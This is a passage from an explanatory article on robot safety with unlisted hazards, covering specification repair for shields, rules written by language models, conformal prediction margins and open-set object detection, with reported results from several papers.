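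The slicer, like the dog on the stairs, does not trigger the checker. Even if something else started the repair, it could not add the missing rule. Georgescu and colleagues prove that any behaviour that satisfied the old rules also satisfies the repaired ones, and carrying a slicer past someone satisfied the old rules. A repaired shield may block more actions than before, but only to enforce a rule that was already in the specification. In Seaquest, for instance, some depths became unsafe once the oxygen fell faster.

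### When dropping everything counts as a repair

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, define exactly what a valid repair is. Let A be the assumptions, G the guarantees and τ the observed history that broke A. A new pair A′ and G′ is valid if

- τ is consistent with A′,
- A′ is weaker than A, meaning that it allows everything A allowed and more,
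- G′ is weaker than G or equivalent to it, and
- some controller can achieve G′ whenever A′ holds.

Replacing every assumption and every guarantee with "true" meets all four conditions, because any history is consistent with "true" and any controller satisfies it. If the kitchen robot repaired its specification this way after the honey incident, it would have a provably correct shield that let it hold a knife against a visitor. The definition therefore needs another criterion to rank the valid repairs.

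Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. One of the paper's examples is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two devices turns on a shared data connection. One rule forbids the arbiter to grant access while the connection is locked, but the specification also includes the assumption that the connection is never locked. When a lock did occur, an earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule, so it removed the rule just when it was first needed. A better repair keeps every rule and weakens the assumption from "never locked" to "always eventually unlocked".

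Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel rank repairs by how much they preserve. They prefer stronger guarantees and, where the guarantees are equal, stronger assumptions. They acknowledge that preferring stronger assumptions seems to conflict with the usual idea of robustness, which is to assume as little about the world as possible. But they reason that if a system drops more assumptions than the evidence requires, it may also have to drop guarantees it could have kept. The drawback is that each remaining assumption could turn out to be false. After one sticky knife, for example, the learner might assume that a knife sticks for at most one step, but a thicker spill could make it stick for longer.

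The paper's algorithm searches for repairs by weakening formulas in small ways. It can add a condition to the "if" part of a rule, add an alternative to the "then" part, or replace "now" with "eventually". Some of these small edits weaken a rule a great deal. Replacing "now" with "eventually" in the knife rule would give `G F ¬(holding_knife ∧ person_near)`, which lets the robot hold a knife beside someone for an hour, provided that it stops at some point.

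On five standard case studies, the algorithm found a repair that kept all the original guarantees. A simpler method that could only delete formulas lost guarantees in three of the five. For the mine pump, deletion could only produce a pump that never stops or one that never starts. But to find the better repairs, the algorithm had to examine 831 specifications for the arbiter and 4,571 for the mine pump, which has only two sensors and one switch. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel conclude that the method is too slow to use during operation. They recommend predicting failures and computing the repairs in advance, which again limits the robot to situations that somebody anticipated.

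### Rules written by a language model

None of these repair methods can create a new proposition. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that can, using a vision-language model (VLM) to write predicates, or yes-or-no tests, while the robot works. Before each action, the model lists the names, states and properties of the visible objects, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves similar cases from a memory of past hazards and writes new predicates as Python code. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the code, and the guard blocks the action if any predicate detects a risk.

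A second part of the guard covers hazards that develop over time. The model works out from the instruction which actions must come before, soon after or immediately after others. For example, the robot may have to turn off a stove within a certain number of steps. If it misses the deadline, the guard inserts the missing action into the plan.

This guard produces a sensor test and a rule for the mandoline slicer if the model recognizes it as sharp, but the model might not. One of the paper's sample predicates checks whether the held object is a knife, a fork or a hammer, which would miss the slicer. The guard also has no equivalent of the other two items on the list. It doesn't compute a winning region, so it can allow an action that is harmless now but leaves the robot with no safe action two steps later.

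*RoboSafe* reports that risks occurred 36.8% less often than with leading alternatives, with task performance close to that of the unguarded agents. The team tested the guard on three agents in a household simulator and also tried it on physical robotic arms. They built its initial memory from one part of a safety benchmark and set aside another part for testing. The test hazards probably resembled those in memory, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of hazard missing from the benchmark.

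New predicates enter the memory if they run without an error, even if they are wrong about what is dangerous. A predicate that treats slicers as dangerous only when wet would be stored, and the model could later retrieve it as an example to follow. The same model also describes the scene and writes the rule, so if it mistakes a slicer for a chopping board, it will write a rule for chopping boards.

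Another source of new rules is the people in the home, who could simply tell the robot what to avoid. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, translate spoken-style instructions into LTL on the robot's own computer. For example, "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" becomes

`F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2`

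Their translator uses a classifier that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. The team asks it questions such as whether the instruction forbids a place and, if so, which one. For nested instructions, the translator builds the formula one level at a time, choosing a symbol for each open position. Every output is therefore a grammatical formula, but it may not be the one the speaker meant, and a wrong choice near the top carries over to the levels below.

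Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the intended formula. On one of their three benchmarks, a set of instructions for a mining rover, the translator made about ten errors for every 36 made by the most accurate language model they had fine-tuned for the job. It also used roughly a tenth of the time and energy, measured on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, a computer cheap enough for a household robot.

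The translator can take its propositions from a fixed list or extract them from the wording, turning "street 5" into `street_5`. Extraction lets people name things that aren't on a list. Someone could say "never carry the slicer near anyone", and a suitably trained translator could produce a correct formula containing `slicer`. But no sensor test sets `slicer`, so unless another program connects the word to a detector, the proposition stays false and the rule counts as satisfied whatever the robot does. The person who gave the instruction still believes it is in force.

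### Approving a rule and waiting for it

All these methods include some automatic check on a new rule. The synthesis tool checks that a controller can obey it, the Python interpreter checks that the code runs, and the translator can produce only grammatical formulas. None of these checks can show that the rule is the right one. Yang and colleagues had a person check each formula before their monitor used it. In a home, that person would normally be a resident, who can judge whether the robot should keep slicers away from people but will find it hard to foresee that the same rule will keep the robot out of the kitchen whenever there are guests.

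One option would be to let the robot add prohibitions on its own but require a person's approval to relax a rule. A mistaken prohibition can freeze the robot, but people will notice that, whereas they may not notice a mistaken permission until someone is hurt. However, any repair that weakened a guarantee would have to wait for a person, which would be a problem in a mine with rising water or in any home where everyone is asleep.

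The robot also has to do something during the wait, including while the new shield is being computed. Corsi and colleagues keep the old shield, which is sound for stationary obstacles but not for the slicer, because the old shield allowed the robot to carry it past people. Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent, which is harmless in an Atari game because the game can be paused too. But a robot that pauses beside a toddler while holding the slicer leaves the blade within her reach. The designers would need a fallback that is acceptable under both the old rules and the new ones, such as putting whatever the robot holds on a high surface, and they would have to choose it before knowing what the new rule was about.

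The environment checker starts a change to the specification when a listed quantity breaks an assumption, and the shields of Corsi and colleagues start one when a shape comes into view. The slicer in the gripper triggers neither, so a VLM that judged it dangerous, or a person who happened to be watching, would have to start the change.

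## Statistical guarantees for homes the robot has not seen

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, limits how often a robot's perception will be wrong by more than a set margin in a new home. Repairing a specification depends on someone or something noticing each gap, but conformal prediction does not require identifying what will go wrong. Designers first measure the perception errors in a sample of homes. The method works with any detector, although a poor detector leads to a large margin.

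### From calibration homes to a margin

Suppose a team takes its robot to 19 homes. The detector draws a box around each obstacle, and the team measures how far the obstacle sticks out of its box. The largest overhang in a home is that home's score. Seventeen homes score 12 centimetres or less, one scores 15 and one scores 31.

The robot then enters a twentieth home. If this home is as likely as any of the others to be the worst of the 20, it has one chance in 20 of scoring above 31. The team can therefore enlarge every box by 31 centimetres and claim at least a 95% probability that the boxes will cover all the obstacles in the new home.

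Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With n calibration scores sorted from smallest to largest, s₍ₖ₎ the k-th smallest and ε the acceptable error rate,

`P(s_new ≤ s₍ₖ₎) ≥ 1 − ε, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉`

and the half-brackets mean rounding up. If the team accepts a 10% error rate, k is 18 and the margin shrinks to 15 centimetres. The garment bag in the narrow hallway left 30 centimetres at most between itself and the robot, so the robot could get past with the smaller margin but not with the larger one.

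Because k can't exceed n, the team needs at least 1/ε − 1 homes. That is 19 homes for a 5% error rate, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for one in 10,000. With 18 homes and a 5% rate, k would be 19, but there are only 18 scores, so no finite margin is large enough.

The rule depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Homes drawn independently from one population meet this condition. It probably fails if the 19 homes belong to the company's engineers and the twentieth belongs to a family with triplets.

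### Counting homes instead of images

Suppose the team takes 1,000 photographs in each of ten homes. If it counts each home as one example, the sample supports an error rate no lower than one in 11, or about 9%. Counting each photograph separately would give 10,000 scores and an apparent error rate of one in 10,000. That rate would be misleading because the robot's next thousand images will all come from an eleventh home, where a single lamp or glass door may make many of them go wrong.

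*Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) addresses this problem in robots that map their surroundings. Map data are correlated in space and time, which pushes the coverage of each robot's map below the target. Its method restores coverage by combining maps from a team of robots, but most homes will have only one robot.

The guarantee is also an average over homes. Suppose that people sleep on floor mattresses in 2% of homes, and that the detector fails in every one of them. It can then fail about 3% of the time in the other homes, and the overall error rate will still be about 5%. Calibration may not correct this, because a sample of 99 homes would contain about two such homes, and the margin is the 95th smallest score, which leaves room for four homes with higher scores.

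The team could calibrate separately for homes with floor mattresses, but someone would first have to realise that floor mattresses matter. The team would then need 19 such homes, and finding them would mean visiting about 950 homes chosen at random.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration samples. Feldman and colleagues note that the coverage from any one sample follows a Beta distribution. With 19 homes and a 5% target error rate, there is about a 14% chance that the margin's true error rate is above 10%. With 99 homes, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

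### Perceive with Confidence

*Perceive With Confidence* (PwC, 2024) applies this method to robot navigation. It takes a pretrained detector and calculates how much its bounding boxes must grow to contain the real obstacles. Calibration produces one score per room and one margin for all the boxes. A planner treats the enlarged boxes as solid. If they cover the obstacles and the planner keeps the robot outside them, the robot doesn't hit anything, so the statistical guarantee about perception becomes one about collisions.

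The robot's own movement complicates this because the detector's output determines the robot's path, and the path determines what the camera sees next. A larger margin may send the robot around the other side of a chair, where it sees the chair from an angle that was rare in the calibration images. PwC therefore scores each room by the worst error over the positions the robot might occupy, so the error can't exceed that room's score on any route the planner chooses. However, one awkward viewpoint can set the score for a whole room and make the margin larger than necessary for most routes.

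The conference version used 400 simulated rooms for calibration, so at a 5% error rate the margin would be the 381st smallest score. The hardware tests used 30 room layouts, with chairs as the only obstacles. Even if no test failed in 30 layouts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence. Tests of this size can therefore reveal gross errors but can't confirm a low failure rate. The guarantee from a margin computed in simulated rooms holds in real rooms only if the detector's errors are exchangeable between the two.

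In the journal version of the paper, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) report significantly better safety rates than the baselines in rooms with objects that appeared in neither training nor calibration. This is encouraging for homes, but the theorem doesn't apply if the testers choose a kind of object that the calibration rooms could never have contained. In that case, the result is evidence about those objects only.

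A detector can also miss an obstacle, leaving no box to enlarge. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which forecasts the positions of moving objects, gives a missing prediction an infinite score. With 99 calibration homes and a 5% error rate, the margin stays finite if up to four homes have infinite scores. A fifth makes it infinite, and the robot has to treat the whole floor as occupied.

### From shapes to labels

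A later paper, *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), replaces the boxes with ellipsoids and finds the smallest factor by which the ellipsoids must grow to cover the measured points in each calibration environment. Its guarantee applies to the particular calibration sample the team has, which addresses the problem of an unlucky sample of 19 homes.

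Other researchers calibrate what the robot takes each object to be. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, consider robots that must keep a different distance from each class of object, such as one metre from trees and three from cars. The robot divides its map into cells and gives each cell a probability for every class. An environment's score is the largest value of

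`1 − (probability given to the true class)`

over all cells, times and paths. Nobody can check every path, so in practice the team uses a finite set.

The ranked scores give a cut-off, and the robot keeps every class whose probability is high enough to pass it. If a cell might be either a tree or a car, the robot stays three metres away. If the required distances leave no route to the goal, the robot explores to gather more evidence. Like PwC, this method calibrates by environment, and its guarantee covers whatever path the robot takes.

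The list of classes is fixed, though, and the guarantee extends the closed-world assumption to sensor readings: a cell within sensor range with no measurement is assumed to be free space. Sundarsingh and colleagues state that the guarantee excludes objects from which the sensor gets no reading. A glass door that returns no depth measurement could be one.

### Homes that differ from the sample

If a company calibrates its robot mostly in suburban houses and then sells it mostly to people in city flats, exchangeability fails. Reweighting can correct this when only the mix of homes has changed. Suppose 20 of 100 calibration homes are flats, but 60% of customers live in flats. The company gives each flat's score a weight of three and each house's score a weight of one half, then finds the margin from the weighted scores. The weighted sample is about as informative as 50 equally weighted homes.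 The method assumes that the company knows its customers' mix of homes and that the flats it visited resemble the customers' flats. It can't help with a type of home missing from the sample, since there is no score to weight.

Adaptive updating adjusts the margin while the robot works. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses it for robots in crowds, because a margin calibrated once isn't designed to follow errors that change. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, use it for object labels. The robot keeps a set of plausible labels for each nearby map cell. After a short delay, an expert, which may be a larger model in the cloud or a person, supplies the true labels. The robot then updates its working error rate:

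`α_next = α_now + γ(α − err)`

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and `err` is 1 if any true label was missing from its set and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. A success raises the working rate by 0.005, which makes the label sets slightly smaller, and a miss lowers it by 0.045, which makes them larger. Nine successes balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10%. If the working rate starts at 0.1, the team's theorem shows that the observed miss rate is within 19/T of the target after T steps, or within one percentage point after 1,900 steps.

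That theorem requires no assumption about how the data behave, but it covers only the average over time, so nine correct steps in an empty hallway can offset a miss beside a toddler. It also covers only scenes the expert has already labelled. To extend it to the scene in front of the robot, Wang and colleagues assume that errors change only gradually from step to step and that past errors carry little information about the next one.

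*CoSMO*, unusually, lets the list of labels grow. A VLM converts both image patches and words into lists of numbers, and the score is the distance between the patch's list and its true label's. Adding a word leaves existing distances unchanged, but it can lower existing probabilities because they must add up to one. A single label always gets a probability of one, while four equally plausible labels get a quarter each. In the team's comparison, the coverage of a probability-based method fell from 100% to 0% as the vocabulary grew from one label to four, while *CoSMO* stayed near 90%.

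The main test used 2,195 simulated trips through scanned buildings. Each class of hazard had its own required clearance, up to 50 centimetres, and a trip ended as soon as the robot came too close.

| Method | Reached all targets | Came too close |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes only | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| Most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Largest clearance for everything | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| *CoSMO*, perfect expert | 13.8% | 9.8% |
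| *CoSMO*, detector as expert | 16.5% | 10.5% |

*CoSMO* reduced violations by about 62% compared with using shapes alone. But over three quarters of its trips with a perfect expert ended in neither success nor a violation. In a smaller test, the robot got stuck in 44% of 330 trips. Wang and colleagues explain that the enlarged obstacles often block corridors and doorways, and they found that success fell less in a more open building.

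*CoSMO* is default-permit for objects the expert hasn't yet named. The robot avoids their shape but gives them no extra clearance, and the guarantee doesn't cover them until the expert has named them and set a distance. In simulation, the robot started with an empty list and discovered all five hazard classes, but the experimenters had already chosen those classes, which included tables, cabinets and showers, and set their clearances.

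The team also ran 30 trials with a four-legged robot. The label sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%, while the single most likely label was right only 58% of the time. The robot reached its goal in 14 trials and came too close to something in five. With a 10% miss rate at each step, the chance of at least one miss during a trip can be much higher, so a per-step rate can't replace a guarantee for a whole home.

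Robust margins keep the single calibration but add an allowance for a shift of limited size. The shift can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. If the distance is at most three percentage points, a margin with a 2% error rate in the old population has at most a 5% rate in the new one. The team would need 49 calibration homes instead of 19. But if 5% of customers' homes are of a kind that the calibration population lacks, the distance is at least five points, and no finite margin computed this way can guarantee 95%.

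Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write the robust margin as

`C_robust = C + Δ(r)`

where C is the ordinary margin and Δ(r) is the allowance for a shift of size r. They acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge, and they try to make it small. Their vehicle measures a "nuisance parameter", an observable quantity such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, a type of generative model, then produces synthetic calibration scores for the conditions measured. The team estimates r from a few real examples, or from the most similar known conditions if it has none.

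They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, whose destinations shifted further sideways in each of ten environments. The diffusion model trained on five environments. Four of the five held-out environments lay between training environments, so the test mostly covered intermediate conditions. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, both the fixed margin and the synthetic scores without an allowance led to safety violations. The robust margins kept safety nearly perfect in all ten environments and met the 90% coverage target. Replanning along the way reduced collisions even for the weaker methods. The calculation took less than half a second per step for 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores, but the vehicle's time step was an eighth of a second, so a real vehicle might need faster hardware.

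In a home, the nuisance parameter could be the amount of clutter or the number of people in the room, but neither would indicate that the robot is holding a mandoline slicer.

### Calibrated requests for help

Conformal prediction can also calibrate a robot's choice between acting and asking. KnowNo (2023) introduced this for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model proposes several next actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps every action that scores above a cut-off set by calibration on example tasks. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. When someone says "put the bowl away" and two bowls are on the counter, putting away either bowl may pass the cut-off, and the robot would then ask which one the person means.

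The coverage formula then gives the probability that the set includes a correct action, so designers can choose an error rate instead of guessing how confident the model should be. *CPNav* (2026) applies the same idea to navigation, guiding a robot's search for an object in an unfamiliar building with calibrated sets of actions scored by a VLM.

Whether the robot asks for help depends on the calibration tasks, just as its margins depend on the calibration homes. If none of the tasks involved an unfamiliar blade, the model may assign high confidence to carrying the slicer past someone at the table. Only that action then passes the cut-off, so the robot doesn't ask for help.

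### Surprises in the calibration homes

A shield has no proposition for a thing nobody listed, but a conformal margin may still cover it. Suppose one calibration home has a harp, another has a half-built canoe, and the robot's new home has a pottery kiln. If the team drew the homes at random and measured every object it found, the scores reflect how well the detector handles unusual objects. The guarantee then covers the kiln even though nobody foresaw it, but as with any other source of error, it holds on average over homes.

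The margin covers the harp and the canoe only if the team included them in its scores. If the team scored only the classes in an existing dataset, the margin is valid only for those classes. Sundarsingh and colleagues' score requires a true class for every cell, so a harp has no valid score unless the list includes a class for it, such as "other". *Predictive Semantic Safety* likewise limits its coverage to the objects and times included in the score, and adds that even with coverage, the robot may have no feasible way to respond.

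The type of score also matters. An overhang score would count the garment bag. It would also count the crawling toddler, even if the detector called her a dog, but the resulting margin would only keep the robot from bumping into her. The mandoline would score close to zero if the detector drew an accurate box around it, even though it could still cut someone.

Feldman and colleagues count such hazards without defining them. A person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops any run that looks unsafe. The software stores the final state of each stopped run and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a certain distance of one of these states. Conformal prediction sets that distance so that the alarm misses at most a chosen fraction of future unsafe runs. The method can work with as few as 25 unsafe examples, and it made a drone safer in experiments with 30 flights across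 six tasks.

An observer could stop a run because of a mandoline even though no rule mentions it. If the robot's recorded state is the same for a mandoline and a chopping board, the alarm will go off for both. The method bounds missed alarms but not false ones, so the robot may stop more often. Its guarantee also covers only unsafe runs like those the observer saw. If the observer never saw the robot with a mandoline, those examples include no unsafe runs with one.

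The calibration homes can miss rare surprises. If a surprise occurs in one home in 200, a random sample of 99 homes has about a 39% chance of including it. Surprises also accumulate over time. A team that surveys homes on one afternoon in June gets scores only for June afternoons, when homes have no Christmas trees and few visitors. If each afternoon had an independent 5% chance of a failure, only about 21% of homes would go 30 afternoons without one. To support a 95% guarantee for a whole year, the team would have to leave a robot in at least 19 homes for a year and record the largest error in each.

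## Image tests of detectors that meet unknown objects

The rule `G (u → stop)` makes the kitchen robot stop near any object its classifier marks as unknown, so it only helps with unlisted objects if the classifier marks them that way. Most detectors assign each object a class from a fixed list. When researchers tested such detectors on images of objects missing from the list, the detectors often gave the objects the name of a listed class or drew no box around them.

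### Why a detector names things it has never seen

A detector picks out regions of an image that may contain an object and gives each region a raw score for every class. The softmax function turns the raw scores into confidences:

`p_i = e^(l_i) / (e^(l_1) + … + e^(l_N))`

Here l_i is the raw score of class i and N is the number of classes. The confidences always add up to one.

Suppose a detector has three classes, knife, chopping board and bowl, and the camera is pointed at the mandoline slicer. The slicer is flat and rectangular, so the network gives it a score of 1 for knife, 5 for chopping board and 0 for bowl. The exponentials of these scores are 2.7, 148.4 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The confidence in "chopping board" is 148.4/152.1, or about 98%. All three names are wrong, but the formula divides the full 100% among them because it has no option for "none of these".

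Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which could reveal the problem. If all three scores dropped by six, to −5, −1 and −6, the slicer would look much less like any of the three classes. But every exponential would shrink by the same factor, so the confidence in "chopping board" would still be 98%. High confidence means only that one class fits much better than the others on the list.

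*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) says that a network trained on a closed set of classes is forced to choose one of them. A later paper from the same group, *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021), reports that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, labelled sheep as cows or horses with 90% to 98% confidence when its training had included no sheep.

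Most detectors can also treat a region as background. During training they learn to ignore everything without a label, which includes unlabelled objects as well as walls and floors. The 2021 paper therefore separates "known unknowns", which appear unlabelled in the training images, from "unknown unknowns", which don't appear there at all. A detector has probably learned to ignore mandolines if they sat unlabelled on the counters in its training photographs. If the photographs contained no mandolines, it has learned nothing about them and may well call one a chopping board.

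### What each error does to the shield's labels

Suppose the robot carries the slicer past someone at the table. The vocabulary now includes `u`, and the detector finds the person correctly.

| Detector's output | Label | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|
| Slicer named "chopping board" | {`person_near`} | Lets the robot carry on |
| Slicer named "knife" | {`person_near`, `holding_knife`} | Orders it down |
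| Slicer treated as background | {`person_near`} | Lets the robot carry on |
| Slicer rejected as unknown | {`person_near`, `u`} | Stops the robot |

Misnaming an object can protect the person by luck, as it does when the detector calls the slicer a knife. It can also cause false alarms. If the detector mistakes the garment bag for a person, the robot will put its knife down whenever it passes the bag. Treating an object as background never adds a proposition, so it can't protect the person by luck. Neither error makes `u` true, so the stopping rule counts as satisfied while the robot drives on.

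A detector that can reject unknown objects can also reject a known one by mistake. If it rejects an ordinary knife in the gripper, the label is {`person_near`, `u`}, without `holding_knife`. The robot stops, but the knife rule no longer requires it to put the knife down, so it may stand next to the person still holding it.

### From open-set recognition to open-world detection

Research on classifiers that can label an input "none of the known classes" predates these detectors. In *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) trace it to Scheirer and colleagues, who formalized open-set recognition in 2013. Scheirer and colleagues' classifier limited the risk of giving a known label to an input far from the training examples. In 2016, Bendale and Boult extended open-set recognition to deep networks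 by replacing softmax with a function that reserves some probability for unknown classes.

These classifiers label a whole image, whereas a robot's detector must also find the objects in it. Dhamija and colleagues formalized the problem of unknown objects for detectors in 2020, after noticing that detectors often reported them as known ones. In 2021 Joseph and colleagues proposed open-world detection, in which the detector flags unknown objects and later learns them as new classes once someone labels them. Zhou and colleagues object that setting up this method requires labelled examples of unknown objects, which a designer wouldn't have for things nobody listed.

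### Tests with robots and indoor scenes

The 2017 study by Miller and colleagues used 30,000 rendered images of 1,000 indoor scenes. The scenes contained 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were unknown to the detector. The detector had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes.

The team tested dropout sampling, which runs the detector on the same image up to 42 times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. The method groups boxes that overlap almost completely and averages their class confidences. It then calculates the entropy of the average, `H = −Σ p_i log p_i`, which is low when one class dominates and high when the confidence is spread over several classes. The method rejects a detection if its entropy is above a threshold.

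In the slicer example, a single run that gives 98% to "chopping board" has an entropy of about 0.13. If half the runs give 98% to "chopping board" and the other half give 98% to "knife", the average is split almost evenly between the two labels and the entropy rises to about 0.7. With a threshold between these two values, the detector would reject the slicer. But if every run gives the same wrong answer, averaging does not raise the entropy.

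Miller and colleagues counted open-set errors, which are accepted boxes that label an unknown object as a known class. They also calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the detector's boxes that are right with the share of known objects it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Method and setting | F1 score | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| Ordinary detector with an entropy threshold | 0.227 | 12,638 |
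| Dropout sampling, 10 runs, same F1 as the ordinary detector | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| Dropout sampling, 42 runs, same F1 as the ordinary detector | 0.220 | 9,256 |
| Dropout sampling, 42 runs, best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

At an equal F1 score, dropout sampling cut the errors by roughly half. When the team instead set the threshold for the best F1 score, the errors were 75% higher than the ordinary detector's, because a looser threshold accepts more boxes on both known and unknown objects. A designer can get either result from the same network by changing the threshold. Even at its best F1 score, the detector found only 28% of the known objects.

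Each run took 0.05 seconds, so 42 runs took about two seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in that time. Ten runs did as well on errors and would take half a second. Later evidence on dropout sampling is mixed, and Dhamija and colleagues found that it made Faster R-CNN worse on unknown objects.

The 2017 team also ran tests on 75 real images from a robot on a university campus. In one image, the ordinary detector labelled a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. A plain entropy threshold left two of these false detections in place and removed the correct detections of a person. Dropout sampling removed all four false detections and kept the person.

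GMM-Det, the method in the 2021 paper, measures uncertainty from only one run of the detector. It trains the detector so that the raw scores of each known class cluster around a fixed point. It then fits a set of bell-shaped distributions to each cluster and rejects any object whose scores are improbable under all of them. Because it works on the raw scores, it can use the information that softmax discards. It added between three and seven milliseconds per image, whereas running five separately trained detectors added more than 170.

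One of the paper's three tests used images from the humanoid robot iCub that showed a person holding up household objects. The known classes included books, mugs and bottles, and the unknown objects were wallets, pencil cases, hair clips and sprayers. The table shows how many correct detections Faster R-CNN kept at thresholds that let through a given share of the unknown objects it had misnamed.

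| Misnamed unknowns let through | Correct detections kept, best earlier measure | Correct detections kept, GMM-Det |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 55% |
| 10% | 44% | 70% |
| 20% | 63% | 83% |

This is a clear improvement, but the detector would still raise many false alarms in a home. To catch 19 out of 20 misnamed objects, it would have to reject 45% of its correct detections. If every such rejection set `u`, a route past 20 familiar objects would be clear less than once in 100,000 trips, assuming independent errors and one look at each object. A robot can look again from another angle, which would help to the extent that the detector's errors change with the view. The percentages also leave out any unknown object that the detector missed, because they are calculated only from the boxes it drew.

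Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce both errors. They argue that detectors learn to ignore unfamiliar objects because the usual training images leave many objects unlabelled. Their detector, Openset RCNN, therefore first finds candidate objects from location and shape, without using class labels. It then compares each candidate with a learned prototype of every known class, and classifies it as unknown if it is far from all of them.

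One test of Openset RCNN used fully labelled images of tabletop objects, with 28 of the 88 classes known. With all 60 other classes present, an ordinary Faster R-CNN labelled unknown objects as known ones 403,598 times in 38,912 images, about ten times per image. Openset RCNN made this error 89,292 times, about 2.3 times per image. Most of the reduction came from its prototypes. In a second test, on everyday photographs, Openset RCNN found 54% of the unknown objects when there were few unknown classes and 32% when there were many.

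The team also had a robot arm clear a table of three to eleven objects, putting known objects in one bin and unknown objects in another. The arm repeated each task five times. A misnamed object went into the wrong bin, and a missed object stayed on the table. The arm completed more of its tasks with Openset RCNN than with two earlier detectors, but sorting objects into bins doesn't test whether the arm would handle a dangerous object safely.

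A robot built for household chores has used open-set recognition in competition. Shiba, Ono and colleagues (2022), in *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2022 Team Description Paper*, describe a system for RoboCup@Home, a contest for domestic robots in which some objects stay secret until the event. The software takes a cropped image of an object and estimates its class. It then measures how far the image's features lie from the average for that class, using the Mahalanobis distance:

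`d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))`

In this formula, x is the list of features, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the class varies. The distance depends on the spread of the class. A feature value six units from the mug average is three standard deviations away if the standard deviation for mugs is two units, but only one if it is six. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software changes the answer to "unknown".

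The team ran this on a Toyota service robot at the World Robot Summit 2020 and reports that it recognized "some of the unknown objects as unknown". That shows the method can run on a working household robot. The team doesn't report how many unknown objects the robot met or how many known ones it rejected, so the test gives little evidence of how often the method works.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

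Detectors have improved since 2017, though mostly on outdoor tests. A detector produces many overlapping boxes for each object, and it may call one box unknown and the next a known class. In the kitchen, a single slicer could then make both `u` and `holding_knife` true. *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups the overlapping boxes and makes one decision for the whole region. It rescales the raw scores and takes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, so a region that fits every known class badly gets a low total and counts as unknown.

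They report average precision for unknown objects. This score, out of 100, combines how many of the unknown objects the detector finds with how many of its "unknown" boxes are right, across all confidence thresholds.

| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 15.0 | 2.7 | 21.5 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 35.3 | 17.0 | 24.2 | 3.1 |
| FCOS | 41.8 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
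| Tang and colleagues | 38.6 | 19.8 | 40.5 | 13.0 |

The new method scores far higher than dropout sampling on all four tests. It compares less well with Faster R-CNN and FCOS, ordinary detectors to which Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, added only a simple uncertainty test. FCOS still has the best score for animals and comes close for vehicles. Hosoya and colleagues concluded that no method was good enough for practical use, and a score of 13 for traffic signs suggests that this remains true for some kinds of object.

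In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) sorted unknown objects by their similarity to the training classes. Near objects included foxes for a detector trained to detect dogs, and beds for one trained to detect couches. The detectors misnamed near objects more often and missed distant ones more often. Methods for flagging unknown objects identified about 14% of the near ones on average, and between 3% and 9% of the most distant group, which was tested with detectors trained on driving scenes.

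An earlier benchmark hid many of the objects that detectors missed, because its scores measured only how well a method flagged wrong boxes. In one of its test sets, a detector drew no boxes in 59% of the images, and those images did not affect the score. In a home, the results suggest that a detector will more often mislabel a mandoline and more often draw no box around a garment bag. However, the images were general photographs, and a detector trained on indoor scenes would probably miss fewer household objects.

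Recent models still confuse household objects. *Hyp2Former* (2026) presents a model that usually succeeds in outlining unknown objects in everyday photographs, but the model mistook a keyboard for a remote control and a control station for a laptop. Training a detector to flag more unknown objects can also make it flag too many. The method in *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) correctly marked a goat as unknown where other methods called it a cow, but it sometimes reported unknown objects that weren't there.

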